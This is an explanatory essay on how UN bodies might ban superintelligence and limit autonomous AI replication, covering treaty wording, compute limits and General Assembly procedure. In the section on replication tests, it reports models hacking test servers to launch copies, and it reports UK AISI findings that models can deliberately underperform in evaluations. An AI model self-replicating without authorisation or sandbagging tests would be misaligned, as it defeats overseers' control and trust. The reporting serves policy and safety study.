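# Universal UN bodies as forums for banning superintelligence and limiting autonomous AI replication

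## The call for AI red lines and the UN bodies

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on what people may use AI for, or on what AI systems may do or be able to do, that holds whatever the expected benefit. Some proposed red lines concern the most capable systems and would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and autonomous replication, in which an AI system gets copies of itself to run on computers without human authorisation. Only a few companies might build such systems, and almost all frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, are in the United States and China. But a failure could harm every country, and a ban that left out one state capable of building these systems would leave it free to build them. Advocates of a worldwide ban often turn to the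 United Nations because nearly every state belongs to it, but UN bodies differ greatly in what they can decide and whom their decisions bind.

### The Global Call

The most prominent appeal for such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open declaration. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting, as heads of state and government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), also listed 20 partner organisations, along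 with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 signatory organisations. By July 2026, the campaign's website listed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations as signatories.

The signatories come from well beyond the AI safety community. They include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign. They signed as individuals, and the website's list of signatory organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but none of those four companies. No government is on the list. The signatures strongly suggest that eminent people take the idea seriously, but they are weak evidence of what states or companies would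 accept.

The signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to have the lines operational, with robust enforcement, by then. The organisers justified the date by the speed of AI development, citing expert forecasts that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

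The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves open what the lines should be. Its examples include bans on mass surveillance, systems that pass themselves off as human, replication without human authorisation, and handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. Superintelligence as such is not among them. The organisers endorse none of these lines in particular because, they say, scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. This made the declaration easier to sign. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, explained in *AI red lines* that he had signed even though he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the declaration's warning that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for any single prohibition, and especially weak for one that the examples omit.

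Even the route that the declaration's organisers sketched would not have met its literal demand. They wanted a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification (checks that other parties are keeping the agreement) and an independent body to oversee it. They suggested that UN scientists could publish a brief on verifiable red lines and that a UN conference in July 2026 could define a set of them. The last step they proposed for 2026 was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Either step would only have opened treaty talks, and enforcement could not have begun until those talks had succeeded.

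As of December 2026, the demand has not been met. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still calling for agreed international red lines in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Later that month, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which came closer to the joint statement the organisers wanted. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, though exploring an institution is some way short of negotiating a prohibition.

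The UN's timetable now runs past the Global Call's deadline. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would be weaker than what the Global Call sought. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had described it before the summit as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the proposal.

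### The bodies and their vocabulary

The General Assembly is the UN's main deliberative body, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. Much of its work takes place in six main committees, to which every member state also belongs. Each committee debates the drafts in its field and sends those it approves to the full Assembly, or plenary, for adoption. States can also take a draft straight to the plenary. AI has come before two of the committees: the First, which deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second, which deals with economic and financial questions, including development. At the Assembly's 2024 session, the Second Committee recommended 39 draft resolutions and two draft decisions, according to a United Nations meeting summary.

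Committee approval is therefore a strong signal but not yet a decision of the Assembly. In late November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian-sponsored draft on AI governance, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported objections from the United States and the European Union. The plenary takes up the draft in December. The draft concerns the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, so adopting it would not meet the Global Call's deadline either.

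A resolution is a formal decision of a UN body. Resolutions that the Assembly addresses to states are normally recommendations, which states may ignore. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. The Assembly can encourage states to negotiate a treaty and can adopt the finished text.

The Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. A government with doubts may still let a text pass because it thinks the text is harmless or does not want to stand alone. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each state voted. The Assembly used both procedures at one meeting on 26 August 2025, described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It adopted a resolution on AI by consensus. The United States then called for a recorded vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth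 of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions. The United States was willing to be outvoted 114 to 1 on a routine text, so its decision not to force a vote on AI suggests that it saw little in that resolution worth blocking.

The Security Council has 15 members and can adopt decisions that bind every UN member state, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a ban with legal force. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any substantive resolution. The United States and China, which host almost all frontier developers, could therefore each block a ban on what those developers build. They also disagreed at a Council meeting in September 2026, where the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development and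 China's called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The Council is also not a universal body, since 178 member states have no seat at any given time.

Two newer bodies deal only with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, appointed by the Assembly, who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society and others discuss how to govern AI. Neither body makes law, so their relevance to a ban is in what they might contribute before states negotiate one. That depends partly on the terms the Assembly set when it created them.

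### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The Panel and the Dialogue grew out of a wider effort to agree on common principles for digital technology. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, UN member states pledged to improve digital cooperation in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, and Guterres took up the idea in a report the following year. This led to the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the size, membership and working methods of both to be decided later.

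Settling those details took most of a year. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, member states held a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025 and received a "zero draft", the first full negotiating text, on 19 March. They held repeated readings of it in April and May, and revised drafts followed into July. On 26 August the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created both bodies. The text had gone directly to the plenary without passing through a main committee.

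Iraq's delegate, speaking that day for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity and a real part in AI processes. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness. Neither speaker mentions prohibitions in the UN's summary. The consensus was to study and discuss AI, which did not require states to agree on what, if anything, to forbid.

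### The non-military limit

States also agreed that the new bodies would not deal with military AI. The exclusion began in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, where states set out commitments "in the non-military domain". The second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only repeated that description of the Compact. The third, published on 24 June, stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI and did not touch military development or use. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps that wording.

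The Global Call's organisers proposed that the Panel describe verifiable red lines and that the Dialogue help to define them. But their examples include lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without meaningful human control, and AI control of nuclear weapons. Both subjects are outside the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue.

Exempting the armed forces would weaken a ban on superintelligence more than a ban on a particular use of AI. A rule against AI systems that pose as humans would still protect bank customers even if intelligence services ignored it. The danger of superintelligence, however, comes from what the system can do, regardless of who funds it. If a worldwide ban covered only civilian projects, a government could continue the forbidden work under its defence ministry. The same is largely true of autonomous replication, since a system that spreads from a military network is no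 easier to stop than one that spreads from a company's.

Governments have strong reasons to want such an exemption. They regard advanced AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and the same hardware can be used for both. Guterres warned in July 2026 that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. In November he said that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to allAfrica (2026). President Trump, speaking at the UN, claimed that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, CNews reported. A government that sees AI this way gives up little by accepting a scientific panel, provided that the panel stays out of its military programmes. The exclusion may well have helped make consensus possible.

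The Panel can still study dangers of advanced AI, because its remit covers civilian systems and most frontier models come from private companies. Its first thematic brief, published in September 2026, dealt with AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Panel considers control lost when people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. Its findings on how this might happen would also apply to military models, even if the Panel cannot examine them.

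The limit does not bind the General Assembly itself either. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which leaves out civilian AI. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover both military and civilian AI. The Assembly is free to adopt a resolution that does so, but the sponsors would need the support of governments that have so far preferred to keep the two separate.

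## What the two limits would forbid

A government that wanted the Assembly to back a ban on autonomous replication or superintelligence would need to propose a text to the other members. Either ban is easy to state, but it is harder to determine whether a particular system breaks it. Researchers can already test for replication, though the published texts differ on which copies count. Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists.

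### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A rule on AI can forbid a use, a behaviour or a capability. A ban on a use applies to what people do with a system. It could prohibit governments from running social scoring schemes, for example, whichever software they buy. A ban on a behaviour applies to what the system does, whether or not anyone told it to. A ban on a capability applies to what the system could do, even if it never has. A model that could copy itself onto another company's servers but has never tried would be allowed under a behaviour ban but not under a capability ban.

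Whether a rule bans the behaviour or the capability largely decides when authorities can act. They can prove a breach of a behaviour rule only afterwards, when copies may already be running in several countries. Under a capability rule, they can test a model and block its release. But a capability rule covers far more. To replicate, a model has to be able to rent computing power, install software and keep it running, and customers have legitimate reasons to want AI agents that can do all of this.

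Published lists of red lines tend to blur the distinction between banning a behaviour and banning a capability. The World Economic Forum (2025) separated harmful uses by humans from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of the latter. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines sort their examples the same way and also list replication as a behaviour. But their wording would prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. This is a ban on a capability, which is much broader than the heading suggests.

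A treaty binds states and cannot bind an AI model, so drafters have to turn the rule into a duty on people. "No AI system may copy itself" becomes an obligation on each state to make somebody prevent it, such as the developer, the company that runs the system, or the owner of the computers on which a copy might appear.

### Which copies count

The Global Call's organisers based their example on a consensus among senior Chinese and American scientists, who met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The scientists' *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The ban on copying covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

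This is also a capability ban, since it concerns what a system is able to do. It is stricter than the Global Call's example because it requires human help as well as approval, and because it forbids a system from building a different system that matches it. Both texts also cover self-improvement, which a system could in principle do without copying itself.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines self-replication more narrowly, as models creating new copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. These differences in wording matter when the definitions are applied to things that AI systems and their users already do.

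A chatbot service might use server software that starts extra copies of the model when traffic rises in the evening and shuts them down when demand falls, without an engineer approving each one. The operator set this up in advance, so a ban on copying without human authorisation would not apply. The Global Call's example would not apply either if a standing instruction counts as explicit. The Beijing wording is harder to satisfy, because nobody assists with each copy. The operator could reply that the server software makes the copies rather than the AI, but that depends on whether "AI system" means the model alone or the whole service. A treaty could settle the matter by accepting standing authorisation within stated bounds, such as a maximum number of copies on named servers.

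That reply does not work when an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, divides a job among sub-agents. The agent itself decides to start these sub-agents, which are often further sessions of the same model. If the user or developer has allowed sub-agents, the agent is authorised as long as it stays within that permission. An agent allowed to start five sub-agents is not authorised to start five hundred. But if "explicit" meant that a person must approve every copy, the Global Call's wording would outlaw ordinary commercial products. The Beijing wording would also cover sub-agents that run on a different model of similar ability. Drafters would also have to decide whether a new session counts as a copy when the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, never leave the developer's servers.

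Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The person who downloads a model makes the copy, so none of the wordings applies, however many people do the same. This is the right result for a rule about AI systems that act without human authorisation. But if the person then orders the model to spread to other people's computers, a human has, in a sense, authorised the copying. UK AISI's definition excludes this case because somebody prompted the model, and the Global Call's organisers do not specify whose authorisation counts. The Beijing requirement of human assistance, which causes trouble for cloud services, does cover it, because the person who gave the order does not help with each copy. A clearer rule would require permission from both the system's operator and the owner of the computer that receives the copy.

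The clearest case is a system that copies itself to an outside server without being asked. All the wordings cover this, but they take effect at different moments. If the weights have arrived but nobody has run them, the system has made a copy and so has shown an ability that the Beijing statement forbids, but it has not yet broken a rule against getting copies to run. Under either capability wording, the developer was in breach as soon as it built a system that could do this. A developer might answer that its security controls would have stopped the system, so a capability rule must also specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards.

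### What tests of replication have found

How much a capability rule would forbid today depends on what existing models can do. UK AISI tests this with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Its researchers divided replication into the stages a model would have to complete: obtaining its weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run there and keeping it running. They wrote separate tasks for these stages and ran them in a sealed environment, simulating outside services where possible.

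The published trend draws on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to get copies running on new machines and keep them there.

A model that scores 60% might replicate in far fewer than six attempts out of ten, because a real attempt would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and each succeeded independently 60% of the time, the attempt would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), though a model that could retry might do better. The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts. UK AISI thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. When the UK government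 (2025) published the results on 18 December, it repeated that these were controlled tests. A model that fails RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all still might not manage the whole sequence.

A newer experiment, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), tested the whole sequence. Models had to set up working copies on vulnerable test servers. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and that of OpenAI's rose from zero to 33%. But according to the website Live in the Future, the closed models could not reach their own weights, so they launched Qwen, another developer's open model, instead. If that is right, the 81% does not measure self-replication in the ordinary sense. Even the Beijing statement's clause on new systems might not apply, because it covers only systems of similar or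 greater ability, and an open model launched by a stronger closed one may be too weak to qualify. To cover this case, a drafter would have to forbid AI systems from starting any AI system without authorisation, whether or not it is a copy of themselves.

The open models in the experiment did copy themselves, though only because a person had told them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, still rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. Of the two 2025 studies it weighed, Pan and colleagues offered weak support for the capability, and Black and colleagues, who introduced RepliBench, offered weak evidence against it. Neither study showed a model replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles. That remains a fair reason for caution, but both studies are older than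 the May experiment, and a year has made a large difference in this field.

Even if the May result overstates the danger, it matters to treaty drafters because a literal ban on systems capable of replicating might already cover at least one model that anyone can download and no government can recall. Negotiators could avoid this by banning the act of replicating instead, and requiring developers to test for the capability and keep it under control. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers show their domestic authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and that an international body set standards for checking how countries apply this requirement.

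Such a system is only as reliable as its tests. UK AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform in an evaluation when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing so of its own accord, but it could not rule out underperformance that its monitor missed.

### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence limit can only be a limit on capability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin (2026) quotes in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until there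 is "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition is therefore conditional, but its conditions concern safety and consent, so a promise of great benefits would not be enough to lift it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. A treaty would have to specify who decides whether each condition has been met. Scientific consensus requires a body that can credibly report what scientists in many countries think. Public buy-in is even less clearly defined. The Institute supported its statement with a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A worldwide prohibition would presumably need public consent in more than one country, and governments do not agree on how to measure that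 consent.

The campaign's own definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction, quoted in Zvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, requires it to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and most office work but could not run a long project might meet the first definition and fail the second. A campaign can tolerate that difference, but a company would need a single definition to decide whether its next model is legal.

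The word "superintelligence" has caused confusion since September 2026, because the US administration now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. By 12 October a Russian deputy foreign minister was concerned about the renaming, according to a headline linked from Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). An agreement on "super intelligence" might now be about everyday chatbots, and if a ban on "superintelligence" left the term undefined, two states might sign the same text while meaning different things. The difference in spacing is a poor safeguard against this because the UN has six official languages.

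### Training compute as a stand-in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would forbid superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the parties must presume that developers who exceed the draft's limits without authorisation are trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only that a training run was too large, not what the resulting system could have done.

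The draft measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that no one can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before training it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and operations are relatively easy to define and count.

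The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate ceiling of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. Developers have released the weights of many such models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them but might stop people from making them much stronger.

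These limits would stop work well short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that ceiling by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because they think that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. States that agreed to it would be giving up a kind of training that companies already carry out.

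A second rule limits hardware. Anyone with a cluster that has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A developer with an undeclared cluster of legal size could break the main rule only very slowly. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

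A developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to its training code and data, and an estimate of the compute it planned to use, to run anything in the monitored band. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the facility. A technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods and could pause a run if it produced worrying results. The draft aims for worldwide membership but leaves the main decisions to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Its designers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

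Other advocates of a treaty would put the ceiling elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which set compute limits. The prohibitions start at 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. All four are meant to prevent a catastrophe, yet their ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, so a treaty's limit would be a political judgement about how much risk to accept.

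### How progress weakens a fixed limit

Even a well-chosen compute ceiling would become too loose over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, a system that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, ten times the draft's ceiling, could be trained within that limit in about two years. One that needs 10²⁷ FLOP could be in a little over six.

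To keep forbidding the same systems, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year. After about four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, and the draft does not require monitoring of training below that level. The limit on clusters would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Eventually the rules would apply to ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and do not think anyone should.

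The threefold figure is an average, and the estimate is two years old. The transformer architecture, on which today's language models run, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. Developers can also make a system more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training does not cover. A government that relied on the average might get little warning before its limit became useless.

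The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Its parties would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues believe this is practicable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to win support for, since governments would have to police what scientists study. Without it, though, the compute limit would soon lose much of its effect.

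The alternative is to revise the numerical limit quickly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute revised in 2025, proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. Under both proposals, governments would negotiate the prohibition once and specialists would adjust the limit. A treaty that required every state to ratify each new limit would probably fall behind improvements in algorithms.

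Falling limits also make checking harder. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. The first two tasks should remain feasible as limits fall, because inspectors can monitor chips individually and only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Finding undeclared chips becomes unworkable first. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but not necessarily to a location. Satellite images reliably reveal only data centres hundreds of times larger than the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would have to rely on declarations, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility. They did not examine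 how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, a problem that could defeat an agreement even if the technology worked.

### What each limit needs from a forum

An AI system that replicates could run on a server in any country, including one that has never trained a large model. If one state lacked a law against such copies or the means to find them, they could keep running there after every other state had shut theirs down. Developers would still have the first duty, since they can test and secure a model before release. But authorities in every country would need the power to order a shutdown and a way to warn one another.

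Only a few countries can train frontier models, so a superintelligence ban could start with them, but Scher and colleagues argue that it would have to extend to others. They guess that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. If algorithms kept improving, training would require less compute, and more countries would be able to break the ban.

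| What the forum must supply | Replication limit | Superintelligence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be bound | Developers and publishers of capable models, and server operators in every country; so, in the end, every state | First the few states that host frontier training or make advanced chips; then others as the compute needed falls |
| Who must be able to check | Testers with access to models before release; national authorities that can find and shut down copies, and can alert other states | Inspectors with access to data centres, chip records and training runs, whose findings rival powers accept |
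| How often the rule needs revision | The prohibition rarely; the tests with each new generation of models | The compute limit at least once a year on the threefold trend, with an emergency procedure for sudden advances |

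## What the General Assembly can decide

The General Assembly could set up many of the institutions that either ban needs, including a committee to negotiate it and an office to help run it. But it could not order a state to stop training a model or to shut down a copy of one. The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that every member state has joined, gives the Assembly these powers and sets these limits.

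### Powers under the Charter

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter mostly gives the Assembly powers to discuss and recommend. Article 10 lets it discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to member states. Article 11 includes disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and so covers military AI. Article 13 has the Assembly start studies and encourage the development of international law. Article 14 lets it recommend ways to settle any situation it thinks likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. A race to build superintelligence would fall within these articles.

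The Charter also protects the Security Council's role. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them. Neither article would prevent a general resolution on AI, since it would only make recommendations and would not address a particular dispute. Article 12 could block a recommendation after an accident, for example if the Council had taken up the case of an AI system that spread from one country's networks to another's.

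The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It can create subsidiary bodies under Article 22, and under Article 17 it approves the UN's budget and sets the share each member must pay. It could therefore create an inspectorate for data centres and charge every member for it, including the United States and China, but the inspectors would need each state's permission to enter.

The Assembly has so far been cautious about paying for AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that the secretariat of the Panel and the Dialogue would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies. Some experts worried about the two bodies' independence, even though neither inspects anyone. The problem would be much worse for an inspectorate that relied on donations from the companies it inspected.

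### How the Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the Assembly. Under Article 18, most decisions need a simple majority, but "important questions" need two-thirds. These include the budget and recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* count only votes for and against, so abstentions do not affect the result. A decision on an important question passes if

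yes / (yes + no) ≥ 2/3

It needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against. A majority of members, 97 of the 193, must also be present, but they do not have to vote.

Suppose that 90 states vote for a ban on superintelligence, 40 vote against, 55 abstain and eight are absent. Only the 130 votes for or against count, so the ban has 69% and the Assembly adopts it with the support of fewer than half of its members. If five of the abstaining states had voted against the ban, it would have had exactly two-thirds of the vote and still passed. Six more votes against would have defeated it. The United States and China could not block the ban by themselves, but they could if they persuaded enough other states to vote with them.

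The United Nations' *Rules of procedure* require only a simple majority in the main committees, whatever the subject. A draft resolution on peace and security could therefore pass 90 to 60 in committee and fail by the same vote in the plenary, where 60% would not be enough.

The same difference affects attempts to weaken a draft. In committee, opponents need only a simple majority to amend it. In the plenary, amending a proposal on an important question takes a two-thirds majority, but so does keeping any part that states vote on separately. An opponent could request a separate vote on the paragraph that names superintelligence. If another state objected, the Assembly would first decide whether to hold that vote. If the vote went ahead, just over a third of the votes would be enough to remove the paragraph, and the rest could still pass.

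Sponsors have some influence over which majority they need. They will need two-thirds if they present a ban as a matter of international security, but can argue that a simple majority is enough if they present it as a matter of economic development or technical cooperation. However, the Assembly can vote by simple majority to add new categories of "important question", which require two-thirds. A government that did not want to be seen opposing AI safety could vote for the higher threshold and then abstain on the ban.

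### Four routes to a prohibition

The Assembly's quickest route is a declaration of principle, a resolution that nobody should build superintelligence or let AI systems replicate without authorisation. It could pass within a single session, but it would not bind any state. Its main value would be political, as an agreed text for legislators and campaigners to cite.

The Assembly could instead create a negotiating committee or call a conference to write a treaty. The mandate would commit UN staff and money, but states could stay away. It could also settle in advance questions such as whether the talks cover military systems, when they should finish and how negotiators take decisions. Sponsors would have to choose between consensus, which would let the United States or China take part and block the final text, and majority voting, which could produce a treaty that neither country joins.

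Once negotiators have a text, the Assembly can adopt the treaty and open it for signature. States, including those that voted for adoption, are bound only once they have formally consented, usually by ratifying the treaty after approval at home, and the treaty has entered into force. Drafters decide how many ratifications entry into force requires and can name particular states that must be among them. If they named the United States and China, the treaty could not take effect without the states that matter most, but either could delay it indefinitely.

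The Assembly's remaining option is to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what the law already forbids. Article 96 of the Charter allows it to request an advisory opinion on any legal question. Such opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously. In the opinion on nuclear weapons that the Assembly requested, the International Court of Justice (1996) stressed that it states existing law and does not legislate. If the Assembly asked whether a state may let a company build superintelligence, the judges would look for a prohibition in treaties and customary law, and would almost certainly find none specific to superintelligence.

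A question about replication might be more productive. In the same opinion, the Court recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other states. The Assembly could ask whether states have a similar duty towards other countries' computer networks. The opinion does not address this, and the judges might well refuse to extend a rule about the environment to software. If they did extend it, a state might have to take reasonable steps to stop AI systems spreading abroad from its territory, but it could still allow developers to build systems capable of spreading.

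### When resolutions contribute to customary law

Customary international law binds states without a treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The Assembly's recommendations can eventually contribute to such a rule. Under the conclusions attached to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself and can only provide evidence of the rule or help it to develop.

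The 1996 opinion shows how difficult this is. The Assembly first declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in 1961 and repeated this in many later resolutions. Some states told the Court that these resolutions showed a customary prohibition existed. Others replied that the resolutions were not binding and that many states, including nuclear powers, had not supported them.

The International Court of Justice accepted that a series of resolutions can show a legal conviction gradually taking shape. But several of those on nuclear weapons had passed with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions", so the judges took them as a sign of deep concern, not as proof that states in general believed it was illegal to use the weapons. After 35 years, the conviction was still only "nascent", and many states still relied on nuclear deterrence.

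The wording of the resolutions also made them weaker evidence of an existing rule. In the 1961 resolution, the Assembly argued that nuclear weapons were illegal under older, general rules of war. The judges inferred that it knew of no specific rule against them, because otherwise it could have cited one. A resolution calling for a treaty to prohibit superintelligence would have a similar weakness, because it would imply that international law does not yet contain such a ban. It would still be a sensible way to start negotiations.

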